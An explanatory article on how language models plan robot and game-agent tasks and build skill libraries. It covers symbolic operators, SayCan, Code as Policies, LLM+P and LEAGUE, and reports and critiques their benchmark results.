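# How language models plan for robots and game agents and build their skill libraries

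## Skills, symbolic operators and robot programs

A skill library is a stored collection of behaviours that a robot or video-game agent combines into plans. Since about 2022, researchers have used large language models, neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and code, to do the planning. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that write programs for robots, gives the example of a household robot told to put a moka pot on the stove. The model chooses "pick up pot" and then "place on stove", and the robot runs the stored behaviour for each phrase. Such a system can do only what its library covers. If no stored behaviour opens a drawer, the robot cannot fetch a spoon from a closed one, however good the planner is. Newer systems therefore also use the language model to identify missing behaviours, help produce them and save them for later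 tasks.

### Why a fixed set of skills runs out

*LEAGUE* (Cheng and Xu, 2022), which describes a system that trains skills for a symbolic planner, gives two reasons why it is impractical for engineers to supply every behaviour beforehand. Nobody can prepare for all possible tasks, and some behaviours are very hard to program by hand, particularly those that depend on contact, such as pushing a peg into a hole.

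Long tasks are harder because errors compound. If a plan has N steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole plan succeeds with probability p^N. At 95% per step, a ten-step plan succeeds about 60% of the time and a twenty-step plan about 36%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that even at 99% per step, the probability of success falls below one half at 69 steps. The paper treats the formula only as a baseline. An agent that notices and repairs mistakes can do better, and steps that influence one another can push the true success rate well above or below the baseline.

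Robots have done both better and worse than the formula predicts. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026), the controller completed 80% of single subtasks, so the formula predicts 49.6% success on tasks with two to four subtasks and 25.0% on those with five to fifteen. The full system reached 53.8% and 34.3%, but with only 65 and 35 episodes in the two groups, chance could explain both gaps. In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (2026), a humanoid robot did clearly worse than the formula. It had to walk through a door and then go to an object, and it managed both in 71% of simulated trials, whereas the single-task rates multiply to 89%. The door's position varied between scenes, so the robot came out facing different ways, sometimes with the object out of view. Practising each skill alone would not fix this, because the problem is the state in which one skill leaves the robot for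 the next.

There is still a strong reason to learn a task in stages. If a robot needs ten attempts on average to complete one stage by chance, it would need about 10,000 to complete four in a row, but only 40 if it could practise each stage separately. *Don't Drop the BATON* (2026) argues that for robot arms, the exploration needed grows exponentially with the length of an undivided task, but only linearly with the number of new subtasks and boundaries between them if the task is divided.

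### What counts as a skill

In *A Survey of Robot-Learning Techniques*, Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026) count five senses of the word "skill", from a pattern inside a neural network to a product sold in a robot app store. Here a skill is a reusable unit of behaviour, which is close to the definition in *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a procedure that an agent can call later. *SoK* (2026), another survey of agent skills, defines a skill more exactly by four components: the conditions under which it applies, the behaviour itself, a criterion for stopping, and an interface through which the agent calls it. A skill differs from a plan, which the agent uses once, and from a record of a past episode, which cannot be run.

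Skills are stored as trained policies, code functions or written guidance. A trained policy is a function, usually a neural network, that maps what the robot observes to its next action. It can handle variation in appearance and movement without anyone listing the cases, but no one can fix it by editing a line. With a code function, a programmer can read the calls and checks and correct individual lines. Written guidance is text about when and how to act. For example, ASPIRE, a 2026 system of coding agents that Li and colleagues discuss, stores entries that describe a type of failure, the condition for applying a repair, the repair, and sometimes a sketch of code. An agent has to interpret such an entry before acting on it.

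The skill library holds these items, and the agent both plans from it and adds to it. Jena and colleagues count something as memory only if the system writes it while running, keeps it across tasks and retrieves it later, which excludes a fixed set of functions. The functions in such a set are primitives, basic perception and control operations that people supply before learning starts, such as finding an object in a camera image or closing the gripper.

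### Predicates and operators: a peg and a hole

Software that plans over many steps needs a much coarser description of the world than joint angles and camera pixels. A predicate is a yes-or-no statement about objects that a program can test on the current state. Holding(peg1) is true when the gripper is holding that peg, and IsClear(hole1) is true when nothing fills that hole. The symbolic state is the list of all true statements, and any statement not on the list counts as false.

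An operator is a symbolic description of an action by its parameters, its preconditions (what must be true beforehand) and its effects (what becomes false and what becomes true). Cheng and Xu illustrate this with a robot that must pick up a peg and insert it in a hole. Two operators are enough:

| Operator | Parameters | Preconditions | Facts deleted | Facts added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick(?object) | ?object is a peg | HandEmpty(), OnTable(?object) | HandEmpty(), OnTable(?object) | Holding(?object) |
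| Insert(?object, ?hole) | ?object is a peg, ?hole is a hole | Holding(?object), IsClear(?hole) | Holding(?object), IsClear(?hole) | HandEmpty(), In(?object, ?hole) |

The question marks are placeholders. Grounding an operator means putting real objects in their place, so with two pegs and two holes Pick yields two ground operators and Insert yields four. The planner may use a ground operator only if all its preconditions appear in the current state s. It then computes the next state s′ by removing the deleted facts and adding the new ones:

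s′ = (s \ deleted facts) ∪ added facts

The example starts with the peg on the table, in the state {HandEmpty(), IsClear(hole1), OnTable(peg1)}. Both preconditions of Pick(peg1) hold. Pick(peg1) removes HandEmpty() and OnTable(peg1) and adds Holding(peg1), which gives {Holding(peg1), IsClear(hole1)}. These are exactly the preconditions of Insert(peg1, hole1), and applying that operator gives {HandEmpty(), In(peg1, hole1)}. If the goal is In(peg1, hole1), the search ends with the symbolic plan Pick(peg1) followed by Insert(peg1, hole1).

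A plan this short hardly needs a computer, but planning software becomes useful in larger problems, because the number of possible states multiplies with every object while the operators stay the same. *Integrated Task and Motion Planning* (Garrett, Chitnis and colleagues, 2020), a survey of the field, describes a toy kitchen with one robot, a pizza and a book. Five variables are enough to describe this kitchen, yet they allow 600 states. Planners written for the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the most common notation for operators, can search such spaces without built-in knowledge of the particular objects.

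The same example shows two ways a library can fall short. First, it may lack an operator that the task needs. If a second peg already sits in the only hole, IsClear(hole1) is false, and the search ends without a plan because neither operator can make it true by pulling the peg out. Second, the library may include the operator Insert, and the plan may look perfect, but the robot may have no policy that can push the peg in.

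### From symbols to movement

An operator doesn't specify how the arm should move. Task and motion planning (TAMP) works this out by combining the search over symbolic actions with a search for collision-free movements. The planner also has to choose continuous values, such as the grasp and where to place an object, and these choices can force it to change the symbolic plan. In an example from Garrett and colleagues, a robot must put a pot on a burner. The first plan is to pick up the pot and place it there, but the geometry shows that a kettle is in the way, so the planner has to find a new plan that moves the kettle first. Their survey assumes that actions always have the expected result and that the planner knows the shape and position of everything, which is rarely true in real kitchens.

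Symbolic states also leave out information. In *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning*, Silver, Athalye and colleagues (2022) describe a robot that must press buttons and can use a stick for those out of reach. If no predicate expresses reachability, the planner may plan to press every button by hand and fail. Even when the plan uses the stick, Grasped(robot, stick) is true of both a high grip and a low one, though only the low one may reach the far button. They therefore package each operator with a policy and a sampler, which proposes one specific end state among the many that fit the operator's effects. If a proposal fails in simulation, the planner draws another, and if it runs out of draws, it tries a different sequence of skills. The humanoid at the door had a similar problem, because "through the door" was true every time but left out the heading, which mattered for the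 next step.

Reinforcement learning is one way to obtain a missing policy. An agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its policy to collect more of it. A sparse reward arrives only on success, such as when In(peg1, hole1) becomes true, and an untrained robot may never receive one. A dense reward scores progress at every step. For Pick, Cheng and Xu use 1 − tanh(10d), where d is the distance between the centre of the gripper and the centre of the object. With d in metres, the reward rises from about 0.005 at 30 centimetres to 0.24 at ten and 0.90 at one. An open gripper hovering around the peg also earns a high reward under this formula, so the test for a successful pick has to be the predicate Holding(peg1). Someone must also write the dense reward for each new skill.

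A code policy is a program, written by a language model, that calls primitives and skills to carry out a task. It requires no training. In *Code as Policies*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022) showed a model a few instructions paired with Python code, then gave it new instructions. When told to move a can a bit to the right, the program closes the gripper on the can, reads the gripper's position, adds 0.1 to one coordinate and moves there. A planner with a fixed menu would need a skill called "move a bit right". When the generated code calls a function that does not exist, the system asks the model to write it, along with any undefined functions inside it. In their tests, the programs succeeded in 80% of long tasks with unfamiliar attributes and instructions, against 64% for a planner that wrote its steps in ordinary language. But the model wrote each program once and got no report back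 from the robot, so it could not correct a program that failed.

Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are networks that map camera images and an instruction directly to robot actions, without a program. They are usually trained on human demonstrations. If the moka pot should now go on the left burner, changing the target in a program may be enough, but a VLA that fails to follow the new instruction has no explicit target to edit. A program can also call a VLA as one of its skills.

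Success rates for these approaches are hard to interpret or compare without knowing what information the robot had. Privileged state is exact simulator information, such as the position of every object, that a real robot would not have. Li and colleagues tested its effect on Embodied First Exam, a benchmark of coding agents on simulated robots. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 28% of tests with the robot's sensors alone and in 45% when it could also query the exact state of every object.

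### Where researchers test these systems

Much of the robot work runs in simulation. *robosuite* (Zhu, Wong and colleagues, 2020) presents a framework built on the MuJoCo physics engine. It provides simulated robot arms and nine standard tasks, including stacking blocks and fitting nuts onto pegs. Researchers can switch between dense and sparse rewards, and between exact object states and camera images. LEAGUE's tasks run on robosuite.

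Voyager, the agent that made skill libraries of code well known, plays Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and craft them into tools. An agent can act in Minecraft through software commands, so its programs do not have to handle grasping or friction. Voyager's results are therefore more relevant to planning and skill reuse than to physical control.

LIBERO (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) contains 130 household manipulation tasks and is built on Robosuite. Three suites of ten tasks each vary the spatial arrangement, the objects or the goal, and a suite of 100 mixes all three. Each goal is a set of predicates, such as a drawer being open and a bowl being inside it, and the simulator ends the episode when all are true. Each task comes with 50 human demonstrations. Liu, Zhu and colleagues built LIBERO to study robots that learn tasks one after another, and to measure forward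 transfer (earlier learning helps with new tasks) and backward transfer (how the robot does on earlier tasks after learning later ones).

Most developers of VLAs now use LIBERO as an ordinary test of success, and scores are close to the maximum. *Dual-Source Latent Memory Weaving for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports an average of 97.6%. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *LIBERO-PRO* that such scores overstate the models' ability because the test tasks repeat the training tasks with the same instructions, objects and goals, and only slightly different starting positions. Their extended benchmark changes the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task itself or the surroundings. They tested three VLAs, and the scores of models that had exceeded 90% on the original benchmark nearly collapsed when objects moved or the task changed. In the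 suite that varies goals, moving the objects cut the success rates of OpenVLA and π0 to zero and that of π0.5 to 38%. One model, asked for salad dressing, grasped a can of soup that stood in its place, and it behaved much the same as before when the instruction was a string of random letters. A model that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on failed when given both tasks in one instruction.

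LIBERO-PRO has since become a common test for agents that write code. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) follows a protocol of 20 trials on each of ten tasks, or 200 episodes, for each combination of suite and change. Zhou and colleagues ran 50 trials per task, so two scores on the same benchmark can be based on quite different numbers of trials.

### The loop that the systems share

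These systems follow roughly the same cycle, whatever form their skills take. Suppose the robot with the peg has a working policy for Pick and none for Insert. The planner, which may be a language model, a symbolic search or both, decomposes the task into these two steps. The system detects the missing skill when no stored skill matches the second step, or when the robot tries the step and fails. It then acquires the skill. LEAGUE does this by training a policy with reinforcement learning, LRLL (Lifelong Robot Library Learning) by having a language model write code, and ASPIRE by having agents debug a program and record what fixed it.

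A judge then decides whether an attempt succeeded. The judge may be a simulator check, code that a model wrote, a model that looks at images, or a person. Because the peg may have started in a lucky position, more careful systems don't rely on one success. They require a new or revised skill to pass an acceptance test before it enters the library, and they run the test on held-out seeds, which are starting conditions that weren't used to develop the skill. The system stores each skill that passes with a label for retrieving it, such as the name of its operator or a short description. When another task requires putting a peg in a hole, the agent looks up the skill and plans with it as it would with any primitive.

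## Turning an instruction into a sequence of known skills

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot, "I spilled my drink, can you help?" A language model with no information about the robot may suggest a vacuum cleaner, even if the robot can't use one. A planner with a fixed library has to turn the request into skills from that library that the robot can carry out in the room as it is now. Researchers have had the model choose one skill at a time, write a whole program, or describe the problem for a classical planner to solve. Most of the scores below come from models of 2022 to 2024, which are much weaker than today's, so the differences between methods matter more than the scores themselves.

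### Choosing one skill at a time

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built SayCan, in which the model can only choose from a list. Each skill has a policy, a short description such as "pick up the sponge", and a value function, a network that estimates from the current camera image how likely the policy is to succeed. Language models assign a probability to any piece of text, so SayCan uses the model to score every description on the list as the next step. It then multiplies two numbers for each skill:

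score = P(description is the right next step, given the instruction and the steps so far) × P(skill succeeds, given the current state)

The formula assumes that a failed skill makes no progress. The robot runs the skill with the highest score, then the system adds the skill's description to the prompt and scores the skills again. The plan ends when the system selects "done".

The numbers in this example are invented. The robot has to deal with the spill, the sponge is out of sight, and an apple is in front of the gripper.

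| Skill | Model's probability | Estimated chance of success | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sponge | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.315 |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Pick up the apple | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

Multiplying the language model's score by the value function's score selects "find a sponge". The language model's scores alone would select "pick up the sponge", which can't work yet, and the value functions alone don't distinguish finding a sponge from picking up the apple. Once the sponge is in view, the product might be 0.80 × 0.85 = 0.68 for picking it up and 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.045 for finding it again, so the robot picks it up.

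Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, using PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Human raters judged 84% of the plans correct, and the robot carried out 74% of the instructions. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Removing the value functions lowered the share of correct plans in the mock kitchen from 84% to 67%. The drop was largest for 11 instructions that tested whether the system took account of the robot's current situation, for example by starting it partway through a task. For these instructions, the share fell from 64% to 18%, because the same words called for different steps depending on the robot's situation at the start.

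The language model caused 65% of the errors and the value functions 35%. On long tasks the model often stopped too early, for instance after bringing one of two objects. It also had trouble with requests that excluded something, such as a request for a snack that isn't an apple. Asking it to write a short explanation before scoring the skills helped in some of these cases.

Adding a skill to SayCan requires only a policy, a description, a value function and an example for the prompt. When Ahn and colleagues added skills for drawers, all 21 test plans were correct, but the robot completed only 33% of the tasks because the manipulation policies failed when it ran them in sequence. The planner also receives no report when a skill fails. If a grasp slips, the prompt still lists "pick up the sponge" as a completed step, and only the next round of value estimates can reflect what happened.

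### Reporting results back to the planner

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) adds text to the prompt after each step, and the model uses it to choose the next step. The researchers tried reports from a success detector, lists of visible objects, descriptions of progress and answers from people. In one trial, the robot failed to lift a purple block, which the researchers had made too heavy. After a person pointed out the weight, the model proposed finding a lighter block and completed the task.

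Huang and colleagues compared this method with SayCan in the kitchen, and in some trials people deliberately made the skills fail. Over all trials, SayCan completed 30.8% of tasks. Adding success reports raised this to 48.7%, and adding object lists as well raised it to 60.4%. When people interfered, SayCan failed every drawer task and every task that combined driving with handling objects. With both kinds of feedback, the robot completed 44% of the drawer tasks and 75% of the combined tasks. However, people supplied the object lists in this kitchen, so the system with the best result was not fully automatic.

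In a smaller test, a robot arm stacked blocks and sorted objects while the researchers added noise to its movements. The arm succeeded in 20% of runs when the model received a list of objects only at the start. The success rate rose to 45% when the list was updated, 40% when the model was told whether each action had succeeded, and 90% with both. Each task had only ten runs, but the two kinds of feedback clearly address different failures. An updated list includes objects that were hidden at first, and a report of a missed grasp prompts the model to try again.

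The reports can also be wrong. If the detector misses a success, the robot repeats a finished step. If it reports a success that didn't happen, the model plans as if the step were done. Even when the reports were correct, the model sometimes proposed skills for objects that weren't there.

### Writing the plan as a program

SayCan and Inner Monologue consult the language model before every step. In *Code as Policies*, the model can instead write a program that makes the repeated decisions. Liang and colleagues show a short loop for the instruction to keep moving a red block to the right, five centimetres at a time, while it is left of a blue bowl. On each pass, the program reads the positions of the block and the bowl and moves the block if it is still left of the bowl. The model can also write a program that drives a robot sideways until a camera detects an apple.

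Liang and colleagues also tested programs on simulated tasks that required exact spatial reasoning, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line. The programs succeeded in 62% of trials with unfamiliar objects and instructions, while a planner that wrote its steps in ordinary language could not be applied to these tasks. On 37 robotics coding problems, the best model solved 95% when it could define helper functions and 81% when it had to write everything in one piece.

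A loop responds only to the conditions that the model wrote tests for. If it waits for the can to be in the gripper and the detector never recognises the can, the loop never ends, and the robot stays stuck because *Code as Policies* never revises a program after running it. The method also can't express anything that its perception functions can't measure, such as whether a movement was bumpy. It assumes that every instruction is feasible, so it doesn't check whether a needed skill is missing. Liang and colleagues also couldn't tell before running a program whether it was correct.

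For a skill library, though, a program has an advantage over a sequence of choices because, as Li and colleagues point out, it still exists after the task ends. An engineer or another agent can run it from a different starting position, compare it with an earlier version, or store it for later use.

### Leaving the search to a classical planner

Language models of 2023 often lost track of preconditions. In an example from *LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 had to rearrange a tower of five blocks with at most one block directly on top of another. It put block 3 on block 5, and two steps later tried to put block 2 on block 5 as well. A classical planner can't make this mistake because it checks every precondition, but it needs the problem written in a formal language.

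LLM+P describes each task in PDDL, using two files. The domain file contains the predicates and operators, such as Pick and Insert from the peg example, and the problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal. A person provides the domain file and one worked example of a problem file. The model writes the problem file for the new request, a classical planner solves it, and the model translates the plan back into ordinary language.

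Liu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 on 20 tasks in each of seven domains. When rearranging blocks, LLM+P found an optimal plan in 90% of tasks. GPT-4 alone found one in 15% and a correct plan of any length in 30%. In a bartending domain, GPT-4 alone solved no tasks, while LLM+P solved all of them once the planner no longer had to guarantee an optimal plan. Neither method solved any floor-painting tasks. LLM+P failed there because its problem files left out which tiles were connected. Without the worked example, LLM+P scored zero in all seven domains.

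The planner guarantees that its plan fits the problem file, but not that the file describes what the person wanted. If the person asks the robot to put the peg in the hole and the model writes Holding(peg1) as the goal, the planner will return a valid plan that ends with the peg still in the gripper.

In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) measured how often such errors occur. Their benchmark converts the model's file and a reference file into graphs of objects and facts, adds any facts that the goal implies, and checks whether the graphs match. They gave GPT-4o the domain file and a description of the task, but no worked example. Software could read 96.1% of its problem files and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Zuo and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations, including that of LLM+P, for checking only whether a planner could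 solve the file. Some of their reported successes may therefore have been solutions to the wrong problem.

Many of GPT-4o's files failed because the model gave objects types that the domain file didn't define, so its score of 24.8% doesn't mean that it misunderstood three-quarters of the requests. Accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored types. Further training on examples raised the best model, Gemma 2 27B, to 34.2%. These models all date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The gap between "solvable" and "correct" is still a good reason to check what a file means as well as whether it runs.

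*AutoTAMP* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) already included a check of this kind. A language model translates instructions into formulas in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions over time, such as staying out of a room until the robot has reached a key. A rule-based program sends any syntax errors back to the model. A planner then computes a route, and the model compares the resulting sequence of places and times with the original instruction. If they disagree, the model changes the formula and the planner tries again.

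Chen and colleagues compared this with methods in which the model chose the sub-tasks itself and a planner worked out only the movements. The results for a single robot with GPT-4 were:

| Method | House, no hard time limit | House, hard time limit | Locked doors and keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses the sub-tasks | 90–92% | 45–49% | 0% |
| Translation without correction | 43.5% | 42.0% | 42.7% |
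| Translation, syntax corrected | 59.5% | 59.0% | 70.0% |
| Translation, syntax and meaning corrected | 82.5% | 82.0% | 87.7% |

In the house, the robot can travel directly between any two places. Without a hard time limit, most sensible sequences work, and translation only adds opportunities for error. With a strict limit or locked doors, the order of the steps depends on the geometry, so it helps to work out the two together. The tasks involved navigation on flat maps, and the planner had the exact shape and position of every room and obstacle. The results support translation for problems with strict constraints, but the tasks did not test grasping or uncertain perception.

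Direct planning has improved since then. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (Sel, Jia and Jin, 2025) reports that changing how the models were prompted, without adding an outside planner, gave better results on planning benchmarks than earlier methods and human baselines. This weakens the argument that language models need a classical planner to produce good plans, but a classical planner still guarantees that each step is valid under the operators in the file.

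### High-level and low-level primitives

A good score for any of these methods may depend heavily on the functions people supplied. *Code as Policies* gave the model a ready-made function for putting one object on another. *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested models without such help. With high-level primitives, one call returns a suitable grasp for a red cube, but with low-level primitives, the program has to find the cube's pixels, generate possible grasps from the depth image, choose one, convert it from camera to robot coordinates, and calculate the joint angles.

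Fu and colleagues tested 12 models on seven simulated tasks, including lifting a cube, inserting a peg and passing an object between two arms, with 100 trials per task in each condition. When the models had one attempt to write a program, average success was lowest with low-level primitives and no usage examples. It rose when the documentation included examples, rose again with high-level primitives, and was highest when the program could also read exact object positions from the simulator. Program crashes accounted for only part of the lower success with low-level primitives.

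No model matched the human reference programs, which averaged 88.5%. But the comparison favours the humans, because seven of the paper's authors, all experienced robot programmers, could test and debug their scripts before the final trials, while each model had to succeed with its first program.

Most models did better when they could read their program's printed output and error messages and then write more code. Adding raw camera images made results worse than text alone, but adding a written description of what had changed between images improved them. With this kind of feedback, Gemini 3 Pro did better using low-level primitives than it had in a single attempt with high-level ones, and it could match the results it got with high-level primitives and the same feedback. Low-level primitives also allow behaviour that a fixed function may rule out. In one case, the program rejected high-scoring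 grasps from the side because a grasp from above was safer on a table.

High-level primitives don't prevent planning errors either. When told to stack one cube on another, a small open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, wrote a program that moved the gripper over the target and opened it without ever picking up a cube. Fu and colleagues then trained the model by reinforcement learning in simulation, with task success as the reward. On a real robot, the trained model stacked the cubes in 19 of 25 trials, up from 3 before training.

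CaP-Agent0 starts from low-level primitives and recovers some of the missing structure automatically. To build its library, a pipeline collected the successful low-level programs from all 12 models, extracted their functions, and used Gemini 3 Pro to identify those that recurred across tasks, which produced nine helper functions. With this library, written visual feedback, and several candidate programs at each turn, CaP-Agent0 matched or exceeded the human programs on four of the seven tasks. The functions came from the same tasks, so this result alone doesn't show that the library transfers to new ones.

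Success rates on LIBERO-PRO were much lower. When objects changed places, CaP-Agent0 averaged 12–26% across three suites, while the VLA π0.5 reached 17–38%. When the instruction named a different object, CaP-Agent0 did much better than π0.5, at 14–18% compared with 0–1%, but still failed most of the time. Fu and colleagues also found programs brittle for tasks that need continuous adjustment during contact, such as inserting or pouring.

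Better planning can't make up for a missing skill, as a comparison in *MobiAgent* (2026) illustrates. The paper compares its own system with CaP-X on two tasks for a mobile robot, with ten trials each. CaP-X drove to the objects reliably but had trouble grasping them. Grasping was also the only primitive for handling objects in the version tested, so CaP-X could not attempt the pressing and placing steps needed to finish the tasks.

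## Training one policy for each step of a symbolic plan: LEAGUE and its successors

A robot can learn a skill missing from its library by reinforcement learning, with a symbolic plan determining what it practises and what earns a reward. Cheng and Xu took this approach in LEAGUE (Learning and Abstraction with Guidance), published in 2022 and revised in 2023. LEAGUE has no language model. People write the predicates and operators, a classical planner orders the steps, and reinforcement learning trains one policy for each operator. Two later systems, LEAGUE++ and LG-SAIL, use a language model to do much of the work that people do in LEAGUE.

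### Turning an operator into a training problem

LEAGUE's planner uses A* search, which always extends the action sequence with the lowest cost so far plus estimated remaining cost. In the peg example, it finds the plan Pick(peg1), then Insert(peg1, hole1), but the robot can't yet perform either action. LEAGUE creates one policy per operator, regardless of which objects the planner fills in, so Pick(peg1) and Pick(peg2) train the same network.

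The operator's effects define what the reward should encourage. A sparse reward for making Holding(peg1) true would be enough in principle, but Cheng and Xu use robosuite's dense rewards to speed up learning, such as 1 − tanh(10d) for Pick. Here d is the distance from the gripper to the object the planner has chosen, so when the plan calls for Pick(peg2), the same formula rewards moving the gripper toward the second peg.

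Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then adjusts the policy π to maximise

J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( R(xₜ, aₜ, ω) + α H(π(· | x̂ₜ)) ) ]

R is the reward, between 0 and 1, for taking action aₜ in state xₜ while carrying out the ground operator ω. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over many attempts. H is the entropy of the policy, which is high when the policy spreads its choices over many actions, and α sets the weight of the entropy term. Without this term, the robot might settle too early on the first movement that earns a little reward.

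The reward depends on the full state x, but the policy receives only a reduced state x̂:

x̂ = { x(o) : o is a parameter of ω }

The reduced state includes object features only for the objects named in the operator. For Pick(peg1), the policy receives the position and orientation of peg1 and the state of the robot. For Insert(peg1, hole1), it also receives the features of the hole. In a scene with two pegs and two holes, the policy for Pick receives nothing about the other three objects. This makes the skill easier to reuse, because a policy that received data on all four might learn to rely on a coincidence in training, such as the second peg always lying to the left, and fail when that changed. The reduced state also stays the same size no matter how many objects are on the table.

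LEAGUE uses a motion planner to shorten the part of the movement that the robot has to learn. Motion planners are good at finding collision-free paths but bad at tasks like pushing pegs into holes, so the planner brings the gripper to a point 4 centimetres above the object or the placement position, and the learned policy takes over there. Starting this close makes the reward much more informative from the start. Under the formula for Pick, moving one centimetre closer raises the reward by about 0.09 when the gripper is 4 centimetres away, but by only about 0.001 when it is 30 centimetres away.

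### Practising the steps that fail

LEAGUE finds out what to train by attempting the whole task and recording its failures. An attempt runs as follows:

1. The system tests every predicate on the simulator's state, grounds the operators and searches for a plan.
2. It takes the next operator in the plan, saves the exact state of the simulator, and runs the operator's policy until the effects hold or time runs out.
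3. It compares the new symbolic state with the one that the operator predicts. If every predicted fact is true, it moves on to the next operator.
4. If not, it stores the failed skill, the operator with its objects, and the saved simulator state.

An outer loop runs N attempts of this kind. For each stored failure, it trains the policy for K rounds of SAC, starting from the saved state. It repeats this cycle with the updated policies until training converges.

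At first, the robot fails at Pick, so it trains only Pick. Once Pick starts to work, the robot reaches Insert with a peg in its gripper and practises Insert from those states. A skill goes back into training if it fails even once in the N attempts. All versions of an operator share a replay buffer, a store of past experience from which SAC learns, so practice with one peg also helps with the other.

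Cheng and Xu observed this progression in a task where the robot had to put a hammer in a closed cabinet. Early in training, the robot met the preconditions only for Pull, the skill that opens the cabinet, so LEAGUE trained Pull repeatedly. Once the robot could open the cabinet, LEAGUE began to train Pick, and by the end all the skills worked well enough to complete the task. The robot could practise the next step without first having to open the cabinet by chance each time. However, the method depends on restoring saved states exactly, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real robot.

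The success test in step 3 also covers facts that the operator should not change. If peg2 was on the table before Pick(peg1), OnTable(peg2) must still be true afterwards, so knocking peg2 to the floor counts as a failure. But the policy for Pick receives no information about peg2, so it can't learn to avoid it. Cheng and Xu acknowledge that restricting the state in this way may not suit cases where exploration has unintended consequences.

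A skill can fail because of how an earlier skill left things. Suppose Pick leaves the peg tilted in the gripper. Holding(peg1) is true, so Pick passes the test, Insert fails, and LEAGUE trains Insert. This helps only if Insert can learn to cope with a tilted peg, because LEAGUE has no way to trace the failure back to Pick and train a better grasp. The humanoid that came through the door facing the wrong way had the same kind of problem.

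### How LEAGUE compared with other methods

Cheng and Xu built four tasks on robosuite for a simulated Franka Panda robot arm:

| Task | What the robot has to do | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| StackAtTarget | Stack two cubes in a given order on a small target, which the top cube may be occupying | Pick, Place |
| StowHammer | Put two hammers into different closed cabinets, closing one cabinet before there is room to open the other | Pick, Place, Pull, Push |
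| PegInHole | Insert two pegs into two horizontal holes | Pick, Insert |
| MakeCoffee | Take a coffee pod from a closed cabinet, insert it into the machine, and close the lid and the cabinet | Pick, Pull, Push, CloseLid, InsertHolder |

Cheng and Xu compared LEAGUE with five other methods on the first three tasks, using five random seeds. Three of these methods had no symbolic planner of their own. One was plain SAC, and another used a curriculum that starts close to success and gradually moves the starting point back. The third was a hierarchical method based on an earlier system, MAPLE, in which a learned controller chooses from hand-built movements. All three received some information from a correct plan, such as rewards for each completed stage, so LEAGUE wasn't the only method that benefited from knowing the subgoals.

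The other two methods kept LEAGUE's planner. One carried out every step with a motion planner instead of learned policies. The other trained policies as LEAGUE did but gave them the full state rather than the restricted one.

The score was task progress, the sum of the rewards from all stages, scaled from 0 to 1. A robot that puts away one hammer and drops the other still earns part of the score, so a result of 0.9 doesn't mean the robot succeeded nine times out of ten.

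On StackAtTarget, the three methods with a symbolic planner did much better than the others. The motion planner alone performed about as well as LEAGUE, so learned policies brought no clear benefit for picking up and placing cubes. Learned policies did help on StowHammer and PegInHole, which involve more difficult contact. On those tasks, LEAGUE scored far higher than the alternatives, most of which never got beyond opening a cabinet or picking up the first peg.

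The restricted state helped on the same two tasks. Policies given the full state still stacked two cubes well, but they fell behind LEAGUE when they had to ignore hammers and cabinets, or several pegs and holes.

Two of the failures show why long tasks are hard to learn as a whole. On StowHammer, plain SAC learned to grip the hammer by its head, which kept it from slipping, but the hammer then no longer fitted into the drawer. The curriculum method had to divide its training time among all the stages, and often did worse than plain SAC on the early ones. It also failed to reach the goal from some intermediate states, because the robot had to succeed at one stage before it could begin the next.

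### New goals, a new task and a real robot

Since the planner can rearrange the operators, a trained system can attempt goals that it never practised. Cheng and Xu tested this without any further training:

| Task | Goal | Task progress |
|---|---|---|
| StowHammer | Training goal | 0.94 ± 0.21 |
| StowHammer | Swap the hammers' cabinets | 0.90 ± 0.12 |
| StowHammer | Put hammer1 in cabinet0 and keep cabinet1 open | 0.73 ± 0.31 |
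| PegInHole | Training goal | 0.87 ± 0.23 |
| PegInHole | Swap the pegs' holes | 0.53 ± 0.05 |
| PegInHole | Insert only peg1, into hole2 | 1.00 ± 0.00 |

Cheng and Xu describe the loss of performance as small, which is true when the hammers swap cabinets, but progress fell by more than a third when the pegs swapped holes. The score for putting peg1 in hole2 was perfect. If the training goal paired peg1 with hole1, as in the running example, this insertion is half of the swapped task, so the difficulty would come from the other insertion or from doing both in one scene. We can't tell which from an average over all stages.

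In the MakeCoffee experiment, the robot reused Pick, Pull and Push from StowHammer and adapted them to the new task. It learned much faster than when it started from scratch and could complete the whole task, which shows forward transfer. Cheng and Xu did not report testing the adapted skills on StowHammer again, so we can't tell from this experiment whether learning the new task helped or hurt performance on the old one (backward transfer).

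They also tested the skills trained in simulation on a real Franka Panda arm. Using skills learned with two cubes, it stacked three on a target in 8 of 10 trials. It stowed two objects in cabinets in 6 of 10. With so few trials, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, about 44% to 97% for stacking and 26% to 88% for stowing.

The robot located objects with a depth camera and AprilTags, which are printed markers that let software calculate their position and orientation from an image. Before each skill, the system copied the objects' positions into a simulator and ran the policy there. The real arm then repeated the resulting movement without correcting it, even if an object slipped. Some stowing failures occurred because objects slipped, and others because the policy produced no valid movement for the drawer. The stacking failures occurred when the camera couldn't see the markers.

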